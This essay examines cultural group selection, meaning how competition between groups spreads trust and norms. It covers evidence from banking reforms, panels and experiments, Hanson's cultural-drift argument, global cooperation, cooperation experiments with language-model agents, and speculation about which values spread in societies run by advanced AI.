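| US banking reform | States before and after they admitted out-of-state banks | Trust rose by about 1.6 points a year |
| German panel, 2003–2013 | 9,103 pairs of answers five years apart | Among people who changed industry, 10 points more competition went with 4.5 points more trust |
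| Experiment in Paris | Pairs of players with and without a rival pair | 67% trusted others with a rival, 51% without |

The first test is the weakest, because trusting people may choose certain industries. The banking reforms are better evidence. States opened their borders at different times, easier credit then helped new firms start, and trust began to rise about four years later. The German panel follows the same people over time, and trust hardly changed among those who stayed in their industry. People whose trust had been rising were no more likely than others to move to competitive industries, so trust probably wasn't driving the moves.

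The experiment shows most clearly why cooperation rose. In each round, every player had €10 and a new partner. Whatever the two put into a common pot grew by half, and they split it equally. If your partner gives €10, you end with €15 by also giving €10 and with €17.50 by giving nothing. In the competitive version, a pair received its pot only if it had given at least as much as a randomly chosen rival pair. If everyone else gives €10, you still end with €15 by matching them, but with only €10 by giving nothing. Median contributions stayed above €6 for nearly all of the 19 rounds with competition, whereas without it they started near €2 and fell below €1.

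Competition between pairs raised cooperation by making it profitable. No losing pair disappeared or took on a winning pair's habits. Players became more trusting after seeing high contributions from partners and also from rivals, even though the rivals' generosity cost the players money. This suggests that players were revising their opinion of people in general. These results fit the design account as well as they fit cultural group selection.

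The same doubt applies to the firms. Francois and colleagues know each worker's industry but not the norms of each firm, so they can't use the Price equation to separate the growth of cooperative firms from change inside firms. If most of the change happened inside firms, we would still need to know whether managers copied successful rivals, which is cultural group selection, or worked out for themselves that they needed a more cooperative workforce. Handley and Mathew called the firm study the most direct support for the theory to date. The study is good evidence that rivalry between groups makes people more cooperative and trusting, but only weak evidence that selection is the reason.

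### Inventing rules and spreading them

Singh and colleagues accept that groups with better rules displace others. In their view, design mostly explains where rules come from, and competition explains how widely they spread. Shang Yang, a statesman in the Chinese state of Qin, introduced reforms to weaken the slave-owning aristocracy and strengthen the rising landlords he advised. The reforms also mobilised Qin's resources on an unprecedented scale, and Qin went on to conquer its neighbours and found the first unified Chinese empire. In a peaceful case that Ostrom studied in California, water users devised rules to stop the overuse of a groundwater basin, and surrounding districts later borrowed and adapted them.

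I find this division of labour more convincing than either theory alone, but it changes what cultural group selection can predict. In Boyd and Richerson's models, new norms arise largely by accident, and groups then keep them until outside pressure forces a change. If people can foresee the benefits of a better rule, a group may abandon a bad norm without that pressure. Alanya's fishers took ten years to develop their rules, whereas war between small groups takes centuries to spread a norm.

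People can also choose norms that selection between groups would not favour. Tsar Nicholas I of Russia and Franz Joseph I of Austria-Hungary held back factories and railways that would have strengthened their countries, because they feared that workers gathered in cities would organise against them. People in power also influence which norms are copied. After one southern American state passed laws to enforce racial segregation, neighbouring legislatures borrowed and elaborated them, and the people harmed by the laws had little say. The elders who negotiate peace treaties in Kenya are also trying to escape a norm that rivalry rewards, but for a better reason.

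A bad choice can still leave a society unable to compete later. Two successive rulers of Sierra Leone enriched themselves while schools and roads fell apart, and one of them replaced the army with private units loyal to him. When rebels crossed the border from Liberia in 1991, the state could not resist them. By then, people had lived under the rulers' norms for decades.

Supporters of cultural group selection argue that people are usually bad at predicting the effects of complicated changes. This argument is persuasive for norms whose effects take generations to appear, such as rules of inheritance or marriage, but a fisher can see by next season whether a new rota works. Deliberate choice should therefore dominate where results are quick and visible and the people who choose have to live with them. Elsewhere, a norm's survival will depend more on whether the groups that hold it survive.

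## What happens to norms when competition between groups weakens?

States today rarely conquer one another outright, and few collapse, so a society can usually keep norms that serve it badly. The models' predictions for such a world depend on what kept a norm in place to begin with.

A norm should persist after competition weakens if it benefits its followers once most of their neighbours hold it, or if neighbours enforce it by punishment. A burdensome institution that each province would rather do without should decay. Turchin and colleagues assumed this decay in their 2013 simulation, so the simulation is not evidence of how fast it happens. How soon anyone would notice the decay depends on how often communities lose and gain traits. If a community has a 0.2% chance each year of losing a trait it has and a 0.01% chance of gaining one it lacks, a state that begins a long peace with every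 trait would still have about 85% of them after 80 years, and would take about 350 years to fall to half. If both chances were ten times as high, it would have under a quarter left after 80 years.

Self-enforcing norms can also disappear, since a famine or a bad leader can push a village below its tipping point. Suppose that each generation, 1% of the villages with a good norm lose it by accident and 0.25% of the others gain it by accident. The norm ends up in a fifth of the villages. If better-off neighbours also take over 3% of the villages without it each generation and bring the norm with them, it ends up in about three-quarters. Without the takeovers, how common the norm becomes depends only on how easily villages gain and lose it, not on how much it benefits them.

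### Looking for the decay

In 2013, Richerson commented on Turchin's blog that peacemakers create many of the institutions that hold large societies together. Turchin agreed, but replied that rules obliging rulers to promote the public good are burdensome. He predicted that without competition from other societies, they "would collapse internally" as elites became selfish and despotic. He added that the competition need not be violent.

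The 2013 paper's historical example is western Europe after Rome. As the empire broke into province-sized states, parts of the region gradually lost their professional bureaucracies and the schools that had trained literate officials. But the new kingdoms fought one another often, so the example fits a change in the scale of competition better than an end to it.

Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, discuss the European Union, whose six founding members covered almost the same area as Charlemagne's empire. Hostility to the Soviet bloc helped keep the members' quarrels in check. That pressure disappeared after 1989, and in the financial crisis the members failed to agree on a common economic policy. But the Union had also grown to 27 members without adding a layer of hierarchy, which Turchin and Gavrilets consider a separate mistake. Later evidence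 is mixed. Britain left, but in 2020, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the remaining members agreed to borrow together on a large scale to recover from the pandemic. Turchin and Gavrilets expect that a world state, with no outside enemy, would soon split unless people found some other basis for cooperating on that scale.

Political scientists have made similar forecasts about ordinary states. In *War and strong states, peace and weak states?*, Desch (1996) expected the end of the Cold War to break up some states and cause many others to stop growing in scope or shrink slightly. Later evidence gives mixed support at best for rapid decay. In *External Threats, State Capacity, and Civil War*, Gibler and Miller argue that a state's military capacity and its people's shared identity keep increasing after serious threats to its home territory.

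Rivalry seems to help build institutions. *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) studied European countries over 150 years and a larger set of countries since the Second World War, and found that military threats were associated with more investment in education. In the 2014 draft, the result also held for rivalries in a country's immediate neighbourhood instead of its own. But governments don't necessarily close the schools once the threat passes, because by then parents, teachers and employers all want them, and a government that tried would lose support. An institution that began as a burden imposed for war can become self-enforcing. Turchin's model leaves this out, since its traits stay equally fragile however long a community has had them.

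Using opinion polls and a survey experiment that emphasised a threat from China, *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick 2021) concluded that external threats explain little of the political division in the United States, which some people blame on the loss of a common enemy. A later experiment, *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, found no measurable change in partisans' feelings about each other. These results are evidence that threats don't quickly unite people. They are weaker evidence about selection, which works by removing states that fail to unite, over far longer periods than an opinion poll covers.

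A better test would track honest administration or willingness to pay taxes through a long peace, in countries with and without serious rivals, and would measure them directly. As a review on Econlib points out, anyone who says that cohesive groups win must measure cohesion by something other than victories.

### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that competition between cultures has already weakened enough to endanger civilisation. In *Our Big Oops*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that cultures stay adaptive only if they vary enough, and selection among them is strong enough, to keep up with changes in their environment and within the cultures themselves. He compares humanity to a driver who must react quickly enough for the speed of the car and the bends in the road.

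Hanson is worried about norms that people can't easily change by themselves because everyone around them expects conformity. He isn't worried about tools and business methods, which one person or firm can change alone and which are improving faster than ever. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, his worry is based on the view that selection between species does more for adaptation than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

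Three hundred years ago, he argues, conditions were good for selection among cultures. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all reluctant to change, and under the pressure of war, famine or disease, neighbours soon replaced any that went wrong. Nations then absorbed the peasant cultures, leaving a few hundred national cultures, which a single elite culture came to dominate. With health, wealth and peace, cultures hardly ever died. Meanwhile, the world economy began to double in under twenty years, and people came to admire activists who changed norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. Differences in birth rates still select among cultures, but this takes centuries.

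Hanson's essay has no equation, but a simple one shows how these changes add to one another. Suppose that competition closes a share k of the gap between a norm and the version that would best help the group survive, and that internal change adds a random step of typical size σ each generation. In the long run, the typical gap is

σ / √[1 − (1 − k)²]

When σ is 1 and k is 50%, the gap is about 1.2. If competition weakens until k is 5%, the gap grows to 3.2, and if internal change also becomes twice as fast, it reaches 6.4. With no competition, the gap grows without limit.

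Hanson thinks some of the change is a return to the habits of foragers, which farming societies had pushed people to abandon. As that pressure eases, leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity are increasing, while war, work, religion and fertility are declining. He projects that the world's population and economy will peak and decline, and that innovation will then stop. Small religious groups with large families would take over within a few centuries and become rich and peaceful, and then their norms would drift too. He finds no attractive remedy. Dividing the world into many insular cultures would slow innovation, and reviving poverty, war and disease would do obvious and severe harm.

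### Is it drift, and does it matter?

One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that change in a steady direction is not drift and looks more like selection within groups, in which people do what suits them at the group's expense. If so, harsher competition between groups is only one possible remedy. The reader also lists policing from above and enforcement among equals. Alanya's fishers relied on enforcement among equals, and it worked without any rival village.

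Another reader compared Hanson's idea to evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait stops being adaptive because the environment has changed. The two can look alike. For example, a norm of staying in school until 25 may reduce births because the norm drifted or because jobs changed around it, and we can't tell which from a falling birth rate alone.

Selection between groups also continues in areas that Hanson plays down. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene and may obstruct its global solutions*, compare some 200 nations, which take about 250 years to turn over, with an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. They expect culture to evolve much faster among companies. Norms that help firms survive, such as the trust in strangers that rose with competition in American and German industries,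 are therefore still under selection. But firms compete for customers and staff, and a firm can prosper even if its working habits leave its employees childless.

People and governments also continue to copy successful countries. Hanson accepts that people copy the world's elites, but argues that the signs of status they look for are drifting too. This worry is reasonable for family size or fashions in education, where the effects take decades to appear. It is weaker for sewers, courts and central banks, because the problems with a bad version appear fairly soon.

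A more basic disagreement is about values. Some people don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to exist. But people also pass norms to other people's children, as good teachers do. And someone who values democracy and leisure gains little from descendants who survive by giving up both. Hanson's own list of forager habits includes less war and less dominance, which many people would call progress. In the example of the taxed societies, the society that gave its people the best life lost, and weaker competition would have let it survive.

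### Are values converging?

Hanson's argument depends on cultures having become less varied. However, *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* reports that, across the world as a whole, cultures became more different between the 1980s and 2020. Its evidence is the World Values Survey analysis that also found neighbouring countries growing more alike. That analysis, published in 2024, covers 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For 40 questions about values, the researchers measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread in each round of the survey. The spread grew for 27 of the 40.

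| Question | Increase in spread between countries, first to last round |
|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 141% |
| Is prostitution justifiable? | 94% |
| Is euthanasia justifiable? | 61% |
| Is obedience important in children? | 42% |

Rich Western countries account for much of the divergence in values, because they became more tolerant while attitudes in Asia and Africa hardly moved. Sometimes countries moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first survey and the latest round, the share of people who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The divergence also appears among 33 countries with data for each decade, so it did not come from new countries joining the survey. Values in these countries were more distinctive in the 2000s and the 2010s than in the 1990s, but the last two decades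 did not differ significantly, so the divergence may have slowed.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for ordinary situations. Norms still differ across cultures, but the shared shift toward permissiveness is what Hanson would expect, since societies that drift together under a common influence should change in the same direction.

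The World Values Survey samples whole populations, so it can't rule out an elite culture that officials, professors and executives share across borders. It also doesn't compare today's countries with the peasant cultures of 1700, so the number of separate cultures could have fallen enormously while those that remain moved apart. The survey is still evidence against the claim that a single culture now governs most people's values. But the strength of selection matters more for Hanson's forecast. If countries grow and survive equally well whatever their people think of divorce, their differences on divorce, however large, add nothing to the between-group term of the Price equation.

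### One planet, no rivals

Even strong competition between states would not produce norms for looking after the whole planet. Waring and colleagues observe that rules for managing a resource usually appear only once a society has grown to the scale of that resource. Heavy fines for pollution, for example, are more common within nations than between them. Managing the atmosphere would take a global society. Selection could improve such societies only if there were many of them, each with its own planet, and the badly run ones failed, but as Waring and colleagues write, "we have only one patch."

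Cooperation among states is like the two-village example with one village removed. States take the place of villagers, and those that limit their emissions or fishing are the contributors. Since the planet has no rival, the between-group term is zero and only the contributors' losses within the group remain. Suppose a country can cut its emissions at a cost of 1, and the cut is worth 10 to the world, spread evenly over 200 countries. Each country gains 0.05, so the one that made the cut ends up 0.95 worse off than before and 1 behind each of the others. A more valuable cut would not close this gap, because every country shares the benefit equally, like the villages around the lake.

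Competition between states can favour restraint in using natural resources when the benefits stay within the state. A country that keeps its lakes clean keeps its fish as well. Waring and colleagues note that countries protect some resources inside their borders, for example through strategic oil reserves and environmental regulations. Most companies do not depend on one territory, so they have less reason to protect its resources. Selection among companies should therefore favour acquiring energy and materials, even when this causes harm elsewhere.

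Countries with higher scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index emit more carbon per person, and large companies with more revenue emit more in total. Some researchers cite this as evidence that selection now favours emissions, but the evidence is weak because it shows only that successful groups emit more at a given time. To show selection, they would have to find that heavy emitters later grew faster, lasted longer or attracted more imitators because of their emissions.

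Some researchers describe two possible futures. In one, societies cooperate more and build global rules from the bottom up. In the other, they compete more and more directly for shared resources, which selects for aggressive groups and weapons and could end in ecological collapse or a ruinous war. The researchers think the second has more evolutionary momentum, though they admit there is too little evidence to judge how realistic it is. Trade does not easily prevent it, because trade can profit both partners while harming everyone else. When societies copy one another, they spread fossil-fuel technology along with better rules.

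Waring and colleagues place all this in a larger theory that human societies are slowly turning into superorganisms. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that societies seldom reproduce as units. This objection applies to the superorganism theory but not to the argument about the missing rival, which assumes only that states compete and that benefits cross borders.

Global cooperation need not fail. Waring and colleagues point out that the models leave out foresight, and that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals and the Paris Agreement on climate already exist. Negotiators can borrow rules that worked on a lake or in a national market. Agreements also differ from one another, so people can compare them and keep the better designs even though there is no other global society to compete with.

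The most promising designs make a global norm self-enforcing. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. In the example, if the countries that cut emissions imposed a trade penalty of more than 0.95 on any country that did not, every country would do better by cutting. The norm would then persist without competition between groups, as the Turkana norm against cowardice does when age mates fine a coward. But imposing penalties is costly, and a country may prefer to leave that to others.

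Weaker rivalry between states should make a carbon tax or a fishing limit easier to adopt in one respect, because a government that doesn't fear its neighbours can accept falling slightly behind them to protect the atmosphere or fish stocks. But these policies also need honest inspectorates and tax offices, which are among the institutions that Turchin expects a long peace to erode.

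## What do selection experiments with AI agents show?

Nobody can rerun the history of New Guinea without war to see which norms would have spread anyway. Researchers can run a similar experiment with language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that reply to written instructions. Many copies of a model, called agents, play a game, each following its own instructions. The researchers let the instructions of successful agents spread, then repeat the exercise without selection. Most of these experiments select among the agents of a single population, which corresponds to selection within one village. In a few, agents play in several groups at once.

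### A donor game over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a donor game in which each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds the agents paired off, one agent in each pair gave away as much as it liked, and its partner received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so generosity could benefit the donor only if third parties rewarded it. Donors therefore saw what the recipient had last given, and what earlier donors in the chain had given, up to three rounds back. After the game, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined the survivors in the next generation. The experiment ran for ten generations.

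The experiment allows cultural evolution because strategies vary with the partly random output of the models, new agents learn from old ones, and survivors carry their strategies forward. In five runs with each model, agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more cooperative over the generations on average, those based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did not do so reliably, and those based on OpenAI's GPT-4o became less cooperative in every run. When donors could also spend resources to destroy some of a recipient's, Claude agents did even better, but Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

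Even with Claude, cooperation took off in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50–54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This looks like the tipping point in Boyd and Richerson's models, though five runs are too few to establish one. The runs didn't interact, but if they had competed, selection between groups would have had large differences to act on.

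Selection may explain none of the rise in cooperation. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. When the Price equation is applied to agents instead of groups, its first term covers which agents survive, and its second covers how new agents change the strategies they read. If a model makes each new version of a strategy a little more generous, cooperation will rise even when survivors are picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes noted this possibility but did not test it.

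### Selection with a control

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, compared selection in two markets. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. An agent earned 100 units for any answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right more than 80% of the time to make a profit. In the other, each token of output, a word or piece of a word, cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude wrote a new version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, and a new agent started with it. Nobody told the agents about prices or bankruptcy.

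The neutral condition had no money, and each round the researchers replaced two agents at random with rewritten copies of others. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

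Accuracy rose by 57 points when the market fined mistakes, but it also rose by 29 points without any selection. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant, but without that condition researchers would have attributed all 57 points to selection. The fall to 10% is clearer evidence of selection, because rewriting was pushing in the opposite direction.

The charge per token did not penalise mistakes. Agents that write out their working get more sums right, so when the market removed long answers, it also removed correct ones, and accuracy collapsed. This resembles the hitch-hiking in Rowthorn's model. The experiment shows that selection can change individual behaviour quickly, but it has no bearing on groups or norms because the agents never interacted.

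### How much does the model bring with it?

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave agents a shared stock of fish that regrew. Agents chose how hard to fish, could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, saw how the others were doing, and voted each round on a written rule for the group. The researchers withheld the payoff formula so that models could not reproduce a solution from their training text. A run ended when the stock collapsed or an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

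With three of the models, they also removed the information about successful peers, the vote, or both. Societies with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for those that could only learn from successful peers and 27.1 for those that could only vote. Imitation probably helped so little because an agent that overfishes looks successful at first, like the village that overworks its soil. The vote did not help GPT-4o societies, which lasted 17 rounds with only a vote, while the other two models' societies lasted 32. This comparison controls for change without copying or voting, but it includes no selection, because successful societies do not replace failed ones.

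The choice of model mattered more for survival than the mix of altruistic and selfish instructions agents started with. Where fish regrew quickly, differences between seven models explained 28% of the variation in survival, and the mix explained 2%. Where fish regrew slowly, the model explained 6% and the mix again explained 2%, though the effect of the mix depended on the model.

Newer models can be just as inflexible. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Six agents with 40 units each had ten rounds to put a total of 120 units into a common pool. If they fell short, they risked losing everything they had kept, and the researchers varied that risk. Four of the five models gave about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and giving was a pure loss. Telling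 agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced this giving for most models, so it depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

An experiment on movement between groups shows how easily such habits can be mistaken for learning. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the 2006 game in which players choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents played for 15 rounds. Agents running Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens, close to the human average of 18.3. But they chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time over the whole game, so nearly all of them must have chosen it in the first round, before either group had a record. Only 37% of the students in the original experiment chose it in the first round. The agents ended up in the same group as people do, but without having to learn from the other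 group's failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose sanctions 28% of the time, and 69% of its contributions were a quarter of the tokens or less.

If every group runs on the same model and agents keep these dispositions, cultural FST is close to zero, and competition between groups has almost no differences to select on. If groups run on different models, competition can favor one model over another, but the norms that spread then come from a company's training rather than from agents learning from one another.

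### When agents play in groups

Telling agents that they belong to rival teams can change what they do. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had two teams of three agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. They compared three conditions, in which agents played for individual scores, played only against the other team, or played against everyone for both team and personal scores.

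| Model | Individual scores | Other team only | Everyone, with teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The figures are the share of moves that were cooperative. Putting agents in teams raised cooperation in Qwen3 and Phi-4, mostly among teammates. The instructions are enough to explain this. Two teammates earn 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so an agent told to raise its team's score should cooperate with teammates immediately. Like the Dutch students' game, this is evidence about how rivalry changes behaviour, but it does not test selection between groups because no team disappeared or had its strategy copied.

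In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated how strategies written by AI models spread through a population of 512 users. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies as computer code after being told to be either "collective" or "selfish". Each user had one combination of model and attitude, played in randomly formed groups, and tended to copy users who earned more. The researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size.

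| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a resource that regrows | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare ranges from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. The researchers attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, because a group of four is much more likely than a group of 64 to consist entirely of collective users by chance, and such groups do well.

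The simulation has no neutral condition, but random changes switch users between the two attitudes equally often, so without selection about half would be collective. Selection favoured the collective attitude only in the resource game with groups of four, and only slightly. In the other cases it worked against that attitude, though less strongly when groups were small. Players in small groups also recover more of what they contribute. A player who puts 1 unit into the common fund gets back 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Strategies that respond to other players can also influence three partners more easily than 63. These effects could produce much of the pattern without any advantage to groups as such.

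Huynh and colleagues come closer to separating the two levels. They recorded what each model earned in mixed groups and calculated which model would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. When the population was a single group of six, the lowest-contributing model spread and the group succeeded less often. When 30 agents met in randomly drawn groups of six, selection favoured a model that gave exactly its fair share at moderate and high risk.

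The game's rules explain the reversal. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90%, and five agents give 20 units each while the sixth gives 18. The pool misses its target by 2, so the sixth can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2. The sixth does better than the rest of its group but worse than agents in a group that reaches the target, who keep 20 each. With only one group, that second comparison is impossible. This is a small version of Darwin's problem, and the result is relevant to selection between groups, though the copying was calculated and the groups lasted for only one game. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which instructions that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while selection between groups kept them prosocial. Cultural group selection predicts this, but they give no figures for it.

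None of these populations has groups that keep their members and norms for generations and then grow, split, absorb others or disappear, although models of human societies rely most on such groups.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives an idea of how much groups of agents could gain from good rules. It compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single agent that served everyone. When agents serving different researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the single agent. In a simulated clinic, such teams booked urgent patients without leaving a displaced patient unbooked 70.5% of the time. After the experimenters told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call, the teams succeeded 95.3% of the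 time, above the single agent's 84.3%. A group with such rules would have a large advantage over one without them. But the experimenters wrote the rules and no team could copy another, so the experiment did not test whether such rules would spread.

### Behaving alike and holding a norm

Agents that all contribute 5 tokens may share a norm, or they may be imitating one another or have the same habit from training. A norm also requires that they expect this contribution from one another. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play a common-fund game in groups of four for 20 rounds. They tried to tell these explanations apart by asking the agents after each round what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. They tested four small models, with ten runs for each model and condition, and included a baseline in which the agents were not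 asked these questions.

Asking the questions raised contributions in every model, by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, partly because the agents saw their own answers before their next decision. Asking about norms therefore helps to create them. Over the 20 rounds, the agents came to agree on both questions, but more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. Imitation alone could produce agreement on what is typical, so agreement on what is acceptable is the better measure of a norm.

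The models differed in whether an agent's stated standard guided its behaviour. When a Mistral 7B agent gave one token less than it considered acceptable, it tended to give about 0.66 tokens more in the next round, after adjusting for what it thought typical. For GPT-4o-mini the figure was 0.01, and its agents reported no clear standard a quarter of the time. GPT-4o-mini agents could therefore settle on similar contributions with little evidence that a norm guided them. Even Mistral's answers are only text produced on request, and may not reveal what drives its choices.

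The researchers also replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose standard was half the group's. When they did this after 20 rounds, the gap between the newcomers and the rest nearly closed within five rounds. When they did it after only 10 rounds, some of the gap remained. The newcomers may have learned the group's standard, but they ran on the same model as everyone else, so they may instead have drifted back to that model's usual behaviour. Using newcomers that run on a different model would help to show which happened.

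## Which values would gain ground among many self-governing communities with advanced AI?

Suppose AI systems do nearly all the work, and people live in many communities that make their own rules, compete for resources and let anyone leave. Theorists of cultural group selection built their models for people who farmed, fought and raised children, so AI would change many of the conditions those models assume. The last column of the table is inferred from the models, and nobody has data from such a world to test it.

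| Channel | What the models assume | What AI may change | Norms likely to gain (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | People risk their lives in war | Machines fight | Arming and striking early if attack is easier; almost any norm if defence is easier |
| Growth | More children mean a larger group | Output builds more machines | Saving and reinvesting |
| Copying | People imitate what they can see | Methods spread fast | Useful methods, with each community's values largely unchanged |
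| Movement | Newcomers work and fight | Newcomers bring only the wealth they carry | Norms that suit people with wealth |

### Armies without soldiers

In Bowles's models, groups with more members willing to risk their lives win more wars, so war spreads solidarity. If machines do the fighting, a community's strength depends on what it produces and how much of that it spends on weapons. This is close to Levine and Modica's account, in which the society with the most free resources wins, regardless of how its people live. A government with machine soldiers and machine workers also needs its people's goodwill less. The essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from the series Situational Awareness, warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to conquer the world and enforce total control at home.

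In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think that ordinary people could keep a say even when nobody needs their labour. Power can come from the ability to do damage as well as from being useful, and they suggest that societies could find ways to keep some of that power widely shared. People would have to secure this beforehand, because a government already in full control would have little reason to allow it.

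Which values gain ground depends heavily on whether attack or defence is easier. If attack is easier, one aggressive community can force all the others to arm, and norms against putting resources into weapons disappear along with the communities that hold them. If defence is easier, a peaceful community can survive beside an aggressive one. One reader of the transcript of philosopher Joe Carlsmith's July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. Carlsmith often hears people say confidently that defence has this advantage, but he does not share their confidence.

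Even a large defensive advantage may protect a community only temporarily. Suppose a community can hold off a rival up to ten times its size, and the two start at equal size. If the rival grows 2 percentage points a year faster, the community is safe for about 115 years, but if the rival grows 12 points faster, it is safe for only about 19. After that, it needs allies or for its rival to stop growing.

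### Reinvestment instead of births

At present, machines are worth little without people to run them. When rich people save more and build more machines, each extra machine earns less and workers' wages rise, which limits how much richer the savers can become than everyone else. Trammell and Patel argue that this limit will disappear once machines can fully replace workers. Kaufmann expected groups with large families to become dominant, but Trammell and Patel think that after full automation wealth will concentrate among people who start out richest, save the most, take the level of risk that gives the fastest long-run growth, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continue.

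Suppose two communities start with equal wealth and each earn 5% a year on it. If one reinvests 90% of its income and the other 50%, their wealth grows by 4.5% and 2.5% a year. With continuous compounding, the first community is about 55 times as rich as the second after 200 years.

If 0.5% of the frugal community's people and wealth leave each year for the other community and take up its habits, the frugal community levels off at 75% of all wealth. This follows from the formula for a group that grows quickly but loses members, 1 − m/d, where d is the gap in growth and m is the yearly rate of departure. The frugal community's share is sensitive to the return on wealth, because a higher return widens the gap between savers and spenders.

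| Return on wealth | Gap in growth | Frugal community's long-run share if 0.5% leave each year | If 2% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 75% | 0% |
| 10% | 4 points | 88% | 50% |
| 30% | 12 points | 96% | 83% |

Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. If they are right, a low rate of departures will barely slow the growth of communities that save. But returns should fall once land and energy become scarce. Owners of natural resources now receive about 5% of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel think this share could stay low for a long time before rising towards 100% as solar panels and robot factories fill the world. When growth slows, d shrinks and departures matter again, so communities that people like living in could regain ground late in the process.

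A country could also become dominant through growth alone. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, explores how the leading country in AI could come to control more than 99% of world output. According to Forethought's summary of the essay, the country could do this without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm.

A community that saves heavily can still live well. The frugal community in the example spends a fifth as much as the other at first, but its spending overtakes the other's after about 80 years and stays higher. Its members may be patient people who want their grandchildren to live well. A community with expansionist values, which favour acquiring and reinvesting resources over using them, would save just as much and never stop. For the first 80 years or so, an outsider might not be able to tell the patient community from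 the expansionist one.

### Methods spread, and values remain

AI should make it easier to copy a rival's methods, though perhaps not the most valuable ones. RAND describes two views of an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, as they have with earlier technologies. In the other, the leader could make its lead permanent. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a version of Davidson's essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that secrets will leak much less once only AI systems hold them, since there will be no employees to bribe and no human spies. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of some years could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

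Copying richer communities would also help poorer ones less than it used to. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely because imported machines and techniques made underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end when machines no longer need workers. A poor community that copied every method of a rich one would then earn the same rate of return on much less wealth, and would stay behind.

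Rapid copying of technology could make selection on values stronger. Communities now grow at different rates partly because some have better technology. If all of them had the same technology, most of the remaining differences in growth would come from how much they saved, how much they spent on their members and what they refused to do. In the terms of the Price equation, growth would still covary with thrift but no longer with technology.

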